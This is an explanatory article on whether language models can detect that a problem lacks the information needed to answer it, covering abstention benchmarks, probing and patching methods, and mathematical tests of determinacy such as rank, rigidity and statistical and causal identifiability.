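# Can a language model detect that a problem is underdetermined before trying to solve it?

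## What it means to notice that information is missing

A problem is underdetermined when its facts are consistent with two or more different answers to its question. In a simple example from school arithmetic, James runs 3 sprints, 3 times a week, and each sprint is 60 metres long. How many metres does he run in a week? The answer is 3 × 3 × 60 = 540. Without the length of a sprint, we would know only that he runs nine sprints a week, so the total could be 450 metres if each sprint is 50 metres, or 900 if each is 100. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) use this problem in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* to illustrate what they call a missing premise, a fact without which the remaining facts no longer entail exactly one answer.

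A solver who notices the gap does not give a number as the answer. She says that the length of a sprint is missing, asks for it, or gives the part of the answer that does follow, which is that the weekly total is nine times the length of one sprint. Naming the missing fact takes more than sensing that something is wrong. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) uses a smaller problem, in which Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the solver must find how many she has now. In symbols, y = x₀ − x₁, with x₁ = 1. The target, or the quantity to be found, is y, and the useful thing to ask about is x₀, the number of eggs Janet started with. A solver who asks how many eggs Janet ate has not found the gap, because the problem already gives that number.

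Such replies are generally called abstention. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) defines the term broadly, as any response that refrains from directly answering, so a caveat or a partial answer counts as well as a plain "I don't know". A model fails by fabrication when it gives a definite answer to a problem that does not determine one. In an example from *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a model works out the saving on an appliance by adding a $9.99 handling charge that the problem never mentions. The paper also records runs in which the model neither abstains nor fabricates, but keeps returning to the missing information until it reaches its output limit. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (Madiraju, 2026) scores separately whether a reply flags the gap and whether it commits to an answer, since one reply can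 do both.

### Six reasons to abstain

Abstention is the right response to several different defects. The main subject here is one of them, a fact missing from the question itself. The running example can be changed to show each defect.

| Defect | The James problem, altered | What would put it right |
|---|---|---|
| A fact is missing from the question | Nine sprints a week, no sprint length | The length of a sprint |
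| A fact is missing from a supplied passage | "According to his diary, how far does James run in a week?", where the diary records only his times | A fuller diary |
| The facts contradict each other | Nine sprints a week, 60 metres each, 600 metres in all | Withdrawing or correcting a fact |
| The wording has several readings | All the numbers are there, but the question is "How far does he run?" | Choosing between a session and a week |
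| Nobody can answer | How far will James run in the week he turns ninety? | Nothing that anyone could supply now |
| This model does not know the fact | Each sprint is the length of Southend Pier | A reference book |

The easiest distinction to draw is between missing and contradictory facts. Jakovác and Telcs (2026), in *Cognitive Schemas, Laws and Tasks*, describe a task by its givens, its unknowns and the constraints on them. The task is inconsistent if no assignment of values satisfies the constraints, and underdetermined if several do and they differ in ways that matter to the task. A task can be underdetermined without involving numbers. For example, if B is next to A and C is next to B, C may or may not be next to A unless the text specifies how "next to" works. Many datasets label both inconsistent and underdetermined problems "unsolvable", so a model may score well on them largely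 by detecting contradictions.

Li and colleagues distinguish ambiguous wording from a missing fact by the stage at which the problem arises, though both give the solver a reason to ask a question. A solver first turns the words into variables and constraints, then solves for the target. Ambiguity arises at the first step, and each reading may lead to a good answer. In an underdetermined problem, the solver can settle on one reading and still be unable to solve for the target.

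When a question comes with a passage, whether information is missing can depend on which text counts as given. In Madiraju's example, the question asks how many settlements the Normans controlled, and the passage does not say. If the asker adds "given that the Normans controlled 12 settlements of 400 inhabitants", a total of 4,800 inhabitants follows, although the passage still does not support it. Madiraju concedes that a model that computes the total may simply be reasoning from the premise in the question. An evaluator who wants answers based only on the passage has to say so.

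Questions that nobody can answer are a different case, because more detail would not help. One dataset includes "Did we invent math or discover it?" Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Knowing When Not to Answer* that a model should abstain whether the gap is in the question, the passage or human knowledge, but that it need not represent these gaps in the same way.

A problem that omits necessary information is different from one that requires a fact the reader doesn't know. One question in *AbstentionBench* is how much of a drug to give a dog when the prescribed dose is 5 milligrams per kilogram. No reader can answer it, because the dog's weight is not given. The length of Southend Pier, by contrast, is unknown only to readers who never learned it, and models differ in what they have learned. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), three models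 agreed only moderately on which factual questions they could not answer, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.56 to 0.65 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). A test of missing information should therefore avoid problems that require outside knowledge, or it will partly measure what the model knows.

### How a language model produces a reply

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One version of Llama, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). A language model converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vector through a series of layers, each of which adds something to it. The vector at one layer and one token position is called an activation, or hidden state. The model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has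 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, which is modest by current standards.

Inside each layer, a mechanism called attention lets each position draw on the vectors at earlier positions but not later ones. The activation at the word "sprints" therefore cannot encode that no length follows. Only the activation at the last token of the prompt can draw on the whole text, so that is the natural place to look for anything that depends on the whole problem.

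The model uses the final layer's activations at that last position to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the reply is complete. Many models work towards the answer in text called a reasoning trace, which may run to thousands of tokens in models trained for reasoning. The trace becomes part of the model's input, so once it contains the sentence "the length of a sprint is not given", later activations can reflect that sentence much as they would if the user had typed it.

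### Reading a property from activations

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read a property from activations. She collects many problems, labels each 1 if it is underdetermined and 0 if it is solvable, runs the model on them, and saves the activation h at a chosen layer and position. The usual probe then computes

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

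Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and b is a constant. The product w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The sigmoid converts the total, w·h + b, into a number between 0 and 1. This number is p, the estimated probability that the problem is underdetermined. For a toy activation of two numbers, h = (1.5, 1), with w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5, the total is 3 − 1 − 0.5 = 1.5 and p is about 0.82. Training adjusts w and b but does not change the language model. The probe is then tested on problems that were not used in training.

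Researchers use simple probes because a powerful classifier might itself compute whether the facts suffice, using whatever the activation retains of the problem's text. Its success would then be weak evidence that the model had computed this. A linear probe can only measure how far an activation lies along one direction, given by the probe's weight vector w.

Probes are commonly scored by AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose three underdetermined problems get scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three solvable ones get 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The underdetermined problem scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a high value does not guarantee that a fixed threshold will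 catch underdetermined problems. If all six scores were halved, the AUROC would still be 0.89, but no problem would score above a threshold of 0.5.

### Four claims

"Noticing" is a loose word to apply to a machine, and the evidence for it comes in four strengths:

- The model says that information is missing.
- Its activations carry that fact.
- They carry it before the first generated token.
- The model uses it.

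A model's output is weak evidence of what its activations encode. A model that habitually hedges would abstain on the James problem whether or not the sprint length was given, so only a test with the length included would reveal the habit. Good tests therefore pair a solvable problem with a version changed just enough to make it unsolvable. Liu and colleagues also asked their models to explain why the question had no answer, because a model could produce a reply as short as "I don't know" by luck. Even a good explanation doesn't show when the model noticed the gap, because it may report the gap only after a long attempt at a solution has failed.

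A model's activations can also contain information that its written reasoning doesn't express. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026) trained two probes on the same activations, one to predict whether the problem is unsolvable and the other to predict whether the model treats it as unsolvable in its written reasoning. The two probes learned different directions. The paper calls the first direction "knowledge", which overstates the result, because the labels used to train that probe come from the dataset and would be the same for a model that understood nothing.

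To test whether a model represents answerability before it generates its first token, researchers must take the activations before that point. Liu and colleagues sampled them from the reasoning trace. Kamiński and colleagues ran each model once over the prompt, without generating anything, and read the activations at the last token, which is called a prompt-end reading. Both groups could truthfully write that answerability is "linearly decodable", but only the prompt-end reading is evidence about what was present before the model began to write.

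The widest gap is between carrying information and using it. Belinkov stresses in *Probing Classifiers* (2021) that a probe is separate from the model, so a successful probe doesn't establish whether the model uses the information the probe found. For example, a probe could almost certainly learn to distinguish problems about runners from problems about eggs, but this wouldn't show that runners make a model abstain. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tests this point by removing features from activations. Features used by both the probe and the model's output computation mattered substantially more to the output than features used only by the probe.

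To show that the model uses this information, a researcher has to intervene. One method, steering, adds a chosen vector to the activations while the model runs. Another, activation patching, copies an activation from one run into another. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the model completes a prompt about the Colosseum with "Rome", but switches to "Paris" when an activation is copied in from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower. A researcher could run the same experiment on matched pairs by copying an activation from the complete James problem into the incomplete one and checking whether the model stops asking for the sprint length. Kamiński and colleagues ran no intervention, and they state that their results concern decoding, not causes.

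A failed probe is also hard to interpret, because the information may be at another layer or position, or in a form that no single direction captures.

### Two meanings of "before trying to solve"

Strictly, "before" means before the model has generated any token. A signal measured at the end of the prompt meets this condition, and it cannot come from the model's own earlier remarks. However, the model may already have done part of the working before it writes anything, because the prompt has by then passed through dozens of layers of computation. For example, it might have multiplied 3 by 3 and got some way towards a total.

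Under the looser reading, the model can start writing, and the question is whether it notes the gap in its reasoning trace before attempting a solution. That requires a rule for where the attempt begins. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (2026) gives one, devised for systems in which a model should only translate a problem into a program and leave the solving to other software. Text counts as solving if it assigns, tests or rules out values of the unknowns, but not if it only restates the data. By that rule, "I need the length of each sprint" comes before solving, while "suppose each sprint is 100 metres" is part of solving.

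The phrases "we need to know" and "let us assume" often occur in the same trace. *Pause or Fabricate?* (Qiu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes models that write the first and soon afterwards the second. These models state that information is missing before solving the problem, but still fabricate an answer. Timing also matters when interpreting probes on the trace. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) cautions that a probe may find an eventual answer in the activations well before the model's own output favours it. An early probe reading can show when the information becomes available, but the model may not decide to act on it until much later, if at all.

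## When the given facts fix the answer

Probes and behavioural tests both need problems already labelled as solvable or underdetermined. When the facts are linear equations, as in many school problems about prices, ages and distances, linear algebra gives an exact rule for labelling the problem. Statistics and causal inference have rules of the same kind for problems about data. Quicker methods, such as counting equations, can give the wrong label.

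### A test for linear facts

A fact is linear if it sets a weighted sum of the unknowns equal to a known total. If x is the list of unknowns, each fact contributes one row of weights to a table A and one total to a list b, and together the facts can be written as Ax = b. The target is another weighted sum of the unknowns, q = c·x, where c is its list of weights. With three unknowns, for example, c = (1, 0, 0) picks out the first.

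Assume that the facts have at least one solution, x₀. Suppose also that c is a combination of the rows of A, meaning that we can multiply the rows by some numbers a₁, a₂ and so on, add them up and get c. The same combination of the totals then gives the target:

q = c·x = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …

The right-hand side does not contain x, so q has this value in every solution.

Now suppose that c is not a combination of the rows. Split it into c₁ + c₂, where c₁ is the combination of rows closest to c and c₂ is the remainder. The remainder is not zero, and it is perpendicular to every row of A, so Ac₂ = 0. We can therefore add any multiple of c₂ to x₀ and still satisfy every fact. The target, however, changes:

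c·(x₀ + tc₂) = c·x₀ + t|c₂|².

We can give q any value by choosing t. Linear equations alone therefore either fix the target or leave it completely open. Only a further condition, such as requiring lengths to be positive, can narrow the range.

The row space of A is the set of all combinations of its rows, so the facts fix q exactly when c lies in the row space. We can also test this with the rank of A, the largest number of rows we can pick so that none is a combination of the others. Adding c as an extra row leaves the rank unchanged if c lies in the row space and raises it by one if it does not. Behnam (2026), in *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined*, credits the result to a 1973 text by Rao and proves it in one line. Behnam calls a change like tc₂, which alters the unknowns but leaves every fact true, an "invisible change".

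In the James problem, let d be the weekly distance and s the length of a sprint. James runs nine sprints a week, so d − 9s = 0, which gives the row (1, −9). The target d has c = (1, 0), which is not a multiple of that row, so this fact alone doesn't determine the distance. If we add the fact s = 60, with row (0, 1), then (1, 0) = (1, −9) + 9 × (0, 1). Combining the totals 0 and 60 in the same way gives d = 0 + 9 × 60 = 540 metres.

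The given facts can determine the quantity a problem asks for without determining every unknown. If x + y + z = 10 and x + y = 7, a question about z is solvable but a question about x is underdetermined. Subtracting the second equation's row of coefficients from the first's gives (0, 0, 1), so z = 10 − 7 = 3. No combination of the two rows gives (1, 0, 0), so adding that row raises the rank from 2 to 3. The solutions are (x, 7 − x, 3) for every x.

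The equations x + y = 5 and 2x + 2y = 10 don't determine x or y, even though there are as many equations as unknowns. The second equation is twice the first, so the coefficient matrix has rank 1. Adding the row for x, (1, 0), or the row for y, (0, 1), raises the rank to 2, which shows that neither value is determined. The only combinations ax + by that the equations determine are x + y and its multiples.

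Textbooks use "underdetermined" differently. In *Survey of a class of iterative row-action methods*, Ferreira, Acebrón and Monteiro (2024) call any system with fewer equations than unknowns "underdetermined" and any system with equal numbers of each "exactly determined". This usage depends only on the shape of the table A, not on the target, so the system that fixes z counts as underdetermined and the system that fixes neither x nor y counts as exactly determined.

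The row-space test also depends on a solution existing. If we change the second fact to 2x + 2y = 11, the rows stay the same and x + y still passes the test, but one equation makes the sum 5 and the other makes it 5.5. We can detect this by attaching b to A as an extra column and comparing the ranks of the two matrices. As Ferreira and colleagues explain, the facts are consistent if the rank stays the same and contradictory if it rises. Here it rises from 1 to 2. The totals in b matter for this check, but they don't affect whether consistent facts fix the target.

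### Where counting goes wrong

The usual shortcut is to count constraints. Each unknown adds one degree of freedom, each independent equation removes one, and the facts should determine every unknown when none remain. Most of the difficulty is in telling whether the equations are independent. It is easy to see that 2x + 2y = 10 repeats x + y = 5, but an equation can also be redundant because it follows from several others combined, even if no two of the equations are equivalent.

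Behnam gives the example of a developer who wants to know how much each memory stored from earlier tasks contributes to an AI agent's success. Suppose the expected score in an episode is a baseline plus the values of the memories retrieved in it. With four memories, there are five unknowns. If the agent retrieves each possible pair once, there are six episodes and six different equations. Yet we can add 1 to the value of every memory and subtract 2 from the baseline without changing any predicted score. The equations determine the difference in value between any two memories, but not the value of any one memory.

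One episode with a single memory and one with three would close the gap, but a million more episodes with two memories each would not. The problem is widespread because agents commonly retrieve the same number of memories for every query. Behnam checked 55 configurations of 14 standard memory benchmarks and found that the log did not determine the value of any memory in any of them.

Counting equations and unknowns can also make a problem look underdetermined when the facts do fix its answer. The equation x + y = 2 has infinitely many solutions in real numbers, but only one in positive integers, x = y = 1. Word problems often impose such a limit without stating it as an equation. If two children have two kittens between them and each has at least one, each has exactly one.

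The equation x² + y² = 0 likewise has two unknowns and a single solution in real numbers. Neither square can be negative, so both must be zero. The rank test misses this when applied to a linear approximation at the solution. The equation's row in that approximation consists of its rates of change with respect to x and y, (2x, 2y), which is (0, 0) at x = y = 0. The test therefore treats the equation as fixing neither unknown, although it fixes both. If we allow complex numbers, the solution is no longer unique, since x = 1, y = i also works.

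The best-known failure of counting involves frameworks, which are structures of stiff bars connected at their ends by joints that can turn in any direction. Each joint in space has three coordinates, and each bar fixes one distance. A rigid object can still move in six ways, sliding along three axes and turning about three, so a framework with n joints should need 3n − 6 bars to hold its shape. *Generic Rigidity and the Grassmannian* (Heaton, 2026) traces this count to Maxwell in 1864. The count also requires that no group of v joints, where v is at least three, has more than 3v − 6 bars among them, because any extra bars would be wasted.

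The "double banana" passes both parts of the count but is not rigid. One banana is a triangle of three joints plus two more joints, the tips, each connected by bars to all three corners. It has five joints and 3 + 6 = 9 bars, which is exactly 3 × 5 − 6, and it is rigid. The double banana is two of these joined at both tips. It has 5 + 5 − 2 = 8 joints and 18 bars, which again matches the count, since 3 × 8 − 6 = 18. *Rigidity of Graphs and Frameworks* (2025) confirms that no part of it has too many bars either. But each banana can swing about the line through the two tips, like a door on a hinge.

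*Nucleation-free 3D rigidity* (2013) explains the failure. No bar connects the tips, but each banana is rigid and so holds them at a fixed distance. The framework therefore fixes that distance twice, and only 17 of the 18 conditions are independent. *Hyperbanana Graphs* (Clement, Lee-St.John and Sidman, 2013) locates the redundancy in the framework's table of equations, where the row that a bar between the tips would have can be built from the rows of either banana's bars. The paper also constructs similar frameworks in every higher dimension. One condition is redundant, as with 2x + 2y = 10, but here no bar duplicates another.

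The corresponding count in two dimensions, 2n − 3, does work for joints in general position, meaning joints with no special alignment. Pollaczek-Geiringer proved this in 1927, and Laman rediscovered it in 1970. A replacement for three dimensions has been hard to find. In January 2026, Dewar's *A counter-example to Baranyai's combinatorial characterisation for 3-rigidity* showed that one proposed criterion also wrongly classifies the double banana as rigid. Heaton has since given a procedure that decides rigidity in any dimension from the pattern of bars alone, but it isn't guaranteed to be fast.

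### Identifiability in statistics

Statisticians face the same question with noisy data. A statistical model has unknown parameters, and each setting of them implies a probability distribution for the data. A parameter is identifiable if settings that give it different values always imply different distributions. If two such settings imply the same distribution, no amount of data can distinguish them, because even unlimited data would reveal only the distribution.

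The row-space test also applies to noisy data that are otherwise linear in the parameters. Suppose pupils at one school average 60 marks and those at another average 70. A standard model splits each school's average into a common level μ and a school effect, α₁ or α₂. The data can establish that μ + α₁ = 60 and μ + α₂ = 70. These equations fix α₂ − α₁ at 10 but do not fix μ or either school effect.

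Statistical software prints values for all three anyway. Christensen (2024), in *Double Descent*, lists four common conventions for choosing them. With equal numbers of pupils at the two schools, they give these results:

| Convention | μ | α₁ | α₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set μ to zero | 0 | 60 | 70 |
| Make μ the overall average | 65 | −5 | 5 |
| Set α₁ to zero | 60 | 0 | 10 |
| Set α₂ to zero | 70 | −10 | 0 |

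All four lines predict the same marks, so the value α₂ = 70 comes from the convention and is not a finding about the second school.

More data will help only if they vary in a way the old data did not. *Identifiability in penalized function-on-function regression models* (2015) makes this point about regression, where the parameters are all identifiable only if the rank of the table equals the number of parameters. Suppose every pupil in a sample studies either both Latin and Greek or neither. We cannot separate the effects of the two languages, even with ten times as many such pupils. Adding a single pupil who studies only Latin would make both effects identifiable, although estimates that relied on one noisy mark would be imprecise.

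In 1971, the economist Thomas Rothenberg gave the standard test for nonlinear models. It uses the information matrix, which measures how sharply the probability of the data changes as the parameters change. If s is the list of rates of change of the log-probability with respect to each parameter, the matrix is the average of ssᵀ over data generated by the model. The matrix loses rank if a small step in some direction leaves the probabilities unchanged, to a first approximation. Rothenberg showed that a parameter setting is locally identifiable exactly when the matrix has full rank there, if the model is smooth and the rank is constant nearby. For a linear model with bell-curve noise, the matrix has the same rank as the table of equations, so the test is equivalent to the linear one.

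"Locally" means that no other nearby setting implies the same distribution. Global identifiability means that no other setting anywhere does, and full rank does not guarantee it. Suppose that each observation is θ² plus noise with variance 1, so the information is 4θ². At θ = 3 the information is 36, so the rank is full and no nearby value of θ implies the same distribution, but θ = −3 does. At θ = 0 the information is zero, but θ is still identifiable because zero is the only value whose square is zero. Rothenberg's theorem does not apply there because the rank changes as soon as θ moves away from zero.

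A single banana has the same ambiguity. Reflecting one tip through the plane of the triangle keeps every bar the same length but changes the distance between the tips. The bars prevent small changes in that distance but still allow two values for it. A word problem that leads to x² = 9 also leaves two possible answers, 3 and −3, until the reader notices that x is a number of apples and can't be negative.

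### Identifiability in causal inference

Some questions remain open even when we know the distribution of the data exactly. Suppose two coins, X and Y, always agree, with both showing 1 half the time and 0 the other half. Two models fit this distribution perfectly. In one, X is a fair coin and Y copies it. In the other, a hidden fair coin H sets both.

| | X causes Y | A hidden cause sets both |
|---|---|---|
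| Chance that both show 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that both show 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that Y = 1 when we see that X = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that Y = 1 when we set X to 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The models differ in their predictions only when we set X ourselves. Suppose we set it to 1. If Y copies X, then Y will certainly show 1. If H sets both coins, then setting X breaks its link with H, but Y still follows H and shows 1 only half the time. More observations of the untouched coins would not distinguish the models, however many we made. We could distinguish them by setting X in an experiment, or by knowing reliably that X and Y have no common cause and that Y cannot affect X.

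*Symmetries and Causality* (Rabel and Runge, 2026) cites the computer scientist Judea Pearl's description of causal knowledge as extra assumptions about what stays the same when we change something. When we change X, the rule "Y copies X" still holds in the copying model, and the rule "Y copies H" still holds in the hidden-cause model. The paper's own example is a factory that plans to replace one step in a three-step process and has test results for the new equipment. Engineers can combine those results with records of the existing line to predict how the upgraded line will perform, but only if the new equipment works in the line as it did in the tests, which the test results alone cannot establish.

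A solver can therefore have plenty of numbers and still lack the fact that determines the answer. For example, this problem looks complete: "Whenever the hall light is on, the kitchen light is on. If I switch on the hall light, will the kitchen light come on?" The answer depends on how the lights are wired, which the problem doesn't state.

### Existence, uniqueness and stability

In 1902 the French mathematician Jacques Hadamard set out three conditions for what we now call a well-posed problem:

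- A solution exists.
- There is only one solution.
- The solution changes continuously with the data.

A problem that fails any of these three conditions is ill-posed. Contradictory problems fail the first, and underdetermined problems fail the second if we count only distinct answers to the question as solutions. Neither label covers a problem that fails only the third.

Subtracting x + y = 2 from x + 1.0001y = 2.0001 gives 0.0001y = 0.0001, so y = 1 and x = 1. If the second total is 2.0002 instead, the subtraction gives 0.0001y = 0.0002, so y = 2 and x = 0. Changing one total by 0.0001 therefore changes each unknown by 1.

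This pair of equations technically still meets Hadamard's third condition, because the solution changes continuously with the total, though 10,000 times as fast. Mathematicians call such a system ill-conditioned and reserve "ill-posed" for cases where an arbitrarily small change can make the solution jump. This distinction may not help the solver much in practice. If 2.0001 is a measurement rounded to four decimal places, the true total could be anywhere from 2.00005 to 2.00015, and y could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5, even though the equations as written have only one solution.

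Whether the given facts fix the answer also depends on which quantity the question asks for. The solutions (1, 1) and (0, 2) both give x + y = 2, so a question about x + y has the same answer for either one, even though x is 1 in the first and 0 in the second.

Measurement error can also leave a problem with no solution. Ferreira and colleagues describe how a CT scanner reconstructs an image from radiation readings, each of which contributes an equation. Because every reading contains some error, the equations contradict one another slightly and no image satisfies them all. The usual remedy is least squares, which selects the image whose predicted readings come closest to the actual ones. This compromise suits measurement error, but a contradiction in a school problem usually means that somebody misprinted a number.

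### Filling the gap with a preference

When the facts leave the target open, a solver can use regularization, which adds a preference among the solutions and picks the one that satisfies it best. Suppose that Ann and Ben paid £10 between them, so x + y = 10, and the question is how much Ann paid. A common preference is for the minimum-norm solution, the one with the smallest x² + y², which is (5, 5), so Ann paid £5. But this answer depends on the units. If we record Ben's share in pence, the equation becomes x + y/100 = 10, and in the minimum-norm solution Ann pays just under £10 and Ben pays a tenth of a penny. The bill is the same in both versions, so the facts don't determine whether Ann paid £5 or nearly £10.

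Ridge regression, a standard statistical method, applies the preference more gently. For this bill, it minimises (x + y − 10)² + λ(x² + y²), where λ sets the strength of the preference. With λ = 0.5 the result is (4, 4), which adds up to 8 rather than 10. As λ shrinks towards zero, the result approaches (5, 5).

Some methods favour one solution even though nobody has stated a preference. Gradient descent starts from a guess and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce the error. Christensen proves that if it starts from zero and settles on a solution of a linear problem, that solution is the minimum-norm one. If it starts anywhere else, the part of the guess that the data cannot correct stays in the answer. For example, starting from (8, 0), it would end at (9, 1), the nearest point where the shares add up to £10.

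The results carry no warning. Behnam shows that minimum-norm and ridge solutions set the undetermined part of the target to zero, and that the number and its standard error look the same as they would for a target that the data determine. The row-space test therefore has to come before the estimate. (Language models also give one answer where several fit, but the mechanism need not be the same.)

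A Bayesian statistician states her preference explicitly as a prior, a probability distribution over the unknowns before she sees the data. Suppose that from past meals she expects Ann to pay about £6 and Ben about £2, with equal and independent bell-curve uncertainty about each. When she learns that they paid £10 in all, she raises both estimates by £1, to £7 and £3. She still expects Ann to have paid £4 more than Ben, and her uncertainty about that difference is unchanged.

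Christensen's general rule for linear models is that, for any fixed value of the part the data can determine, the data do not change the distribution of the remaining part. If the prior linked the two parts, so that larger bills usually meant a larger share for Ann, learning about the total would change the estimate of the difference, but only through that link.

Using priors is still legitimate. If Ann has paid more at most earlier meals, £7 is a sensible estimate, and more useful than a refusal to someone who wants an estimate. But that estimate depends on both the bill and the history, so it would be wrong to say that the bill alone proves Ann paid £7, even if she did.

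### Facts that the reader supplies

Many problems rely on facts that everyone is expected to know. If James runs three 60-metre sprints every day, how far does he run in a week? The answer is 3 × 60 × 7 = 1,260 metres, but the text doesn't include the 7. If d is the distance and n is the number of days, the problem gives only d − 180n = 0, which doesn't determine d. The reader adds n = 7 without noticing, and the test passes once that row is in the table.

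Other periods have less certain lengths. The total for a month is between 5,040 and 5,580 metres, depending on the month. Many readers would assume a working week has five days and answer 900 metres, a reader who works six days a week would answer 1,080, and a third might ask how many days are meant. Each reader is applying the same test correctly to different facts.

Even the original James problem depends on an unstated convention. Nine sprints of 60 metres give a weekly total of 540 metres only if James does no other running. School problems rely on the reader assuming that the text mentions everything relevant. Without that assumption, almost no word problem would have a definite answer, and a solver would constantly have to ask for more information.

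We also use background knowledge when we translate words into equations or relations. In the "next to" example from Jakovác and Telcs, C is next to A if A, B and C sit at a round table with exactly three places, but not if they are in a row with B in the middle. Either arrangement would settle the question as asked. Jakovác and Telcs contrast this with substituting an easier question, such as whether A and C are connected through someone else, which has an answer but is about a different relation.

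They also describe what they call contextual insufficiency, a failure that no test on the translated problem can detect. Suppose the question is how far apart A and C are, and the solver has translated the text into a list of who is next to whom. The list can't express distance, so the translation can state neither the question nor the answer. The solver has to compare the translation with the meaning of the original text to discover this. A rank calculation can determine whether a set of equations fixes a target, but someone still has to decide which equations follow from the text and its readers' ordinary knowledge.

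## Whether the check can be done without solving the problem

A shop sells only £3 pens and £5 notebooks, and a customer spent £30. How many pens did she buy? Ten pens cost £30, and so do five pens and three notebooks. These two purchases prove that the problem is underdetermined, regardless of how we found them.

If she spent £11, she must have bought two pens and one notebook, but finding that combination doesn't prove it is the only one. We also have to rule out buying no notebooks, which leaves £11 for pens, and buying two, which leaves £1. Neither amount can be spent exactly on £3 pens. With more kinds of goods, there are many more combinations to rule out.

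This asymmetry doesn't arise for linear equations in real numbers. The row-space test gives a short proof in either case, because anyone can check the combination of rows that produces the target. The test doesn't use the totals, so it never computes the answer, but it takes about as much work as solving.

### Working back from the target

For many word problems, a simpler check is enough. Li and colleagues describe backward search, which starts at the target, looks up the facts that mention it, moves on to the other quantities in those facts, and repeats. Consider this problem:

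A school trip costs the coach hire plus the tickets. The coach costs £200 and each pupil's ticket costs £8. There are three pupils to each guide. The trip lasts six hours. What does the trip cost?

1. The cost depends on the coach hire, which is £200, and the ticket bill.
2. The ticket bill depends on the number of pupils.
3. The number of pupils depends on the number of guides.
4. Nothing else in the text concerns the number of guides, so the search stops.

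The cost is undetermined, but knowing the number of guides would be enough to determine it. The search involved no arithmetic and never reached the six-hour figure. If we record the quantities already visited, we need to read each fact only about once, so the work grows in proportion to the length of the problem. Li and colleagues use the number of steps from the target, which they call the search depth, as one measure of difficulty. The search depth here is three.

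Backward search gets stuck when quantities depend on each other. Given x + y = 10 and x − y = 4, the search for x leads to y and then back to x, even though the two equations together give x = 7 and y = 3.

### Checks on the pattern of the equations

A method that Dulmage and Mendelsohn published in 1958 handles such loops. It pairs each equation with a different unknown that appears in it, making as many pairs as possible. An unknown belongs to the underdetermined part of the system if at least one such pairing leaves it out. The equations for x and y above pair off with nothing left over. The school trip has three equations for four unknowns (the cost, the ticket bill, the pupils and the guides), and a largest pairing can leave out any of them, including the cost. Adding "there are five guides" gives a fourth equation, so every unknown can be paired.

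Pairing each equation with a different unknown is fast even for very large systems, but it ignores the coefficients. The equations x + y = 5 and 2x + 2y = 10 can be fully paired with x and y, so the method treats the system as determined, although the second equation only repeats the first. The method can also wrongly report an unknown as undetermined. With x + y + z = 10 and x + y = 7, we can pair the equations with x and y, which leaves z unpaired even though it must be 3. Both verdicts would be right for almost any other coefficients, but word problems often use small round numbers that coincide.

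A stronger check uses the Jacobian, the table of each equation's rates of change with respect to each unknown. We give the unknowns random values, compute the table's rank, and see whether adding a row for the target raises it. Random values almost always give the highest rank the table can have. For the double banana, the rank is 17. Adding a row for the distance between the two tips doesn't change the rank, because the bars already fix that distance. The rank rises to 18 if the added row is instead for the distance from a corner of one banana to a corner of the other, so the bars don't fix that distance.

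But the random positions determine the bar lengths, so the check applies to typical lengths and may be wrong about the lengths in a particular problem. For x² + y² = c, the check classifies x as open, which is correct when c is 25 but wrong when c is 0. To test the problem's actual numbers, we would have to find a solution first and compute the table there.

Causal questions have a check that needs no numbers. In 2006, Shpitser and Pearl proved that an algorithm for identifying causal effects is complete, meaning it never misses an effect that could be identified. Its input is a diagram, assumed to be correct, that shows which variables affect which others and which pairs share a hidden cause. It returns either a formula for calculating the effect from observations or a part of the diagram that proves no formula exists. The proof uses two models that give the same observations but different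 effects, like the two models of the coins. If X affected Y only through a switch that we could observe and that the hidden cause did not directly affect, the algorithm would find a formula.

### Where no shortcut is known, or possible

Sudoku setters need to check that a puzzle has only one solution, which can be hard even though they already know one. Yato and Seta proved in 2003 that, for Sudoku generalized to grids of any size, deciding whether a second solution exists is NP-complete. A proposed second solution is easy to verify, but a fast method for deciding whether one exists would give fast methods for every other problem whose solutions are easy to verify. Most computer scientists doubt that P = NP, the claim that such methods exist. A computer can still check an ordinary nine-by-nine grid easily, because the result concerns how the work grows with the size of the grid.

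AI systems settled several old questions in this field in 2026, but P versus NP was still open on 24 November. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) put his confidence that P and NP differ at 96%. He had lowered it from 97% to 95% after OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the standard logic problem in NP takes exponential time in the worst case.

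That refutation is directly relevant to detecting missing information, because OpenAI's algorithm counts the assignments that satisfy a set of logical facts. We could count once with the target statement true and once with it false. If neither count is zero, the facts don't determine whether the statement is true. However, the algorithm makes no practical difference to this check. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

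For some classes of problems, no algorithm can do the check in every case. A Diophantine equation is a polynomial equation for which only whole-number solutions count. The logician Martin Davis proved in 1972 that no algorithm can decide, for every such equation, whether it has exactly one solution. A computer that tries every combination of whole numbers will eventually find a second solution if there is one, but will run forever if there isn't.

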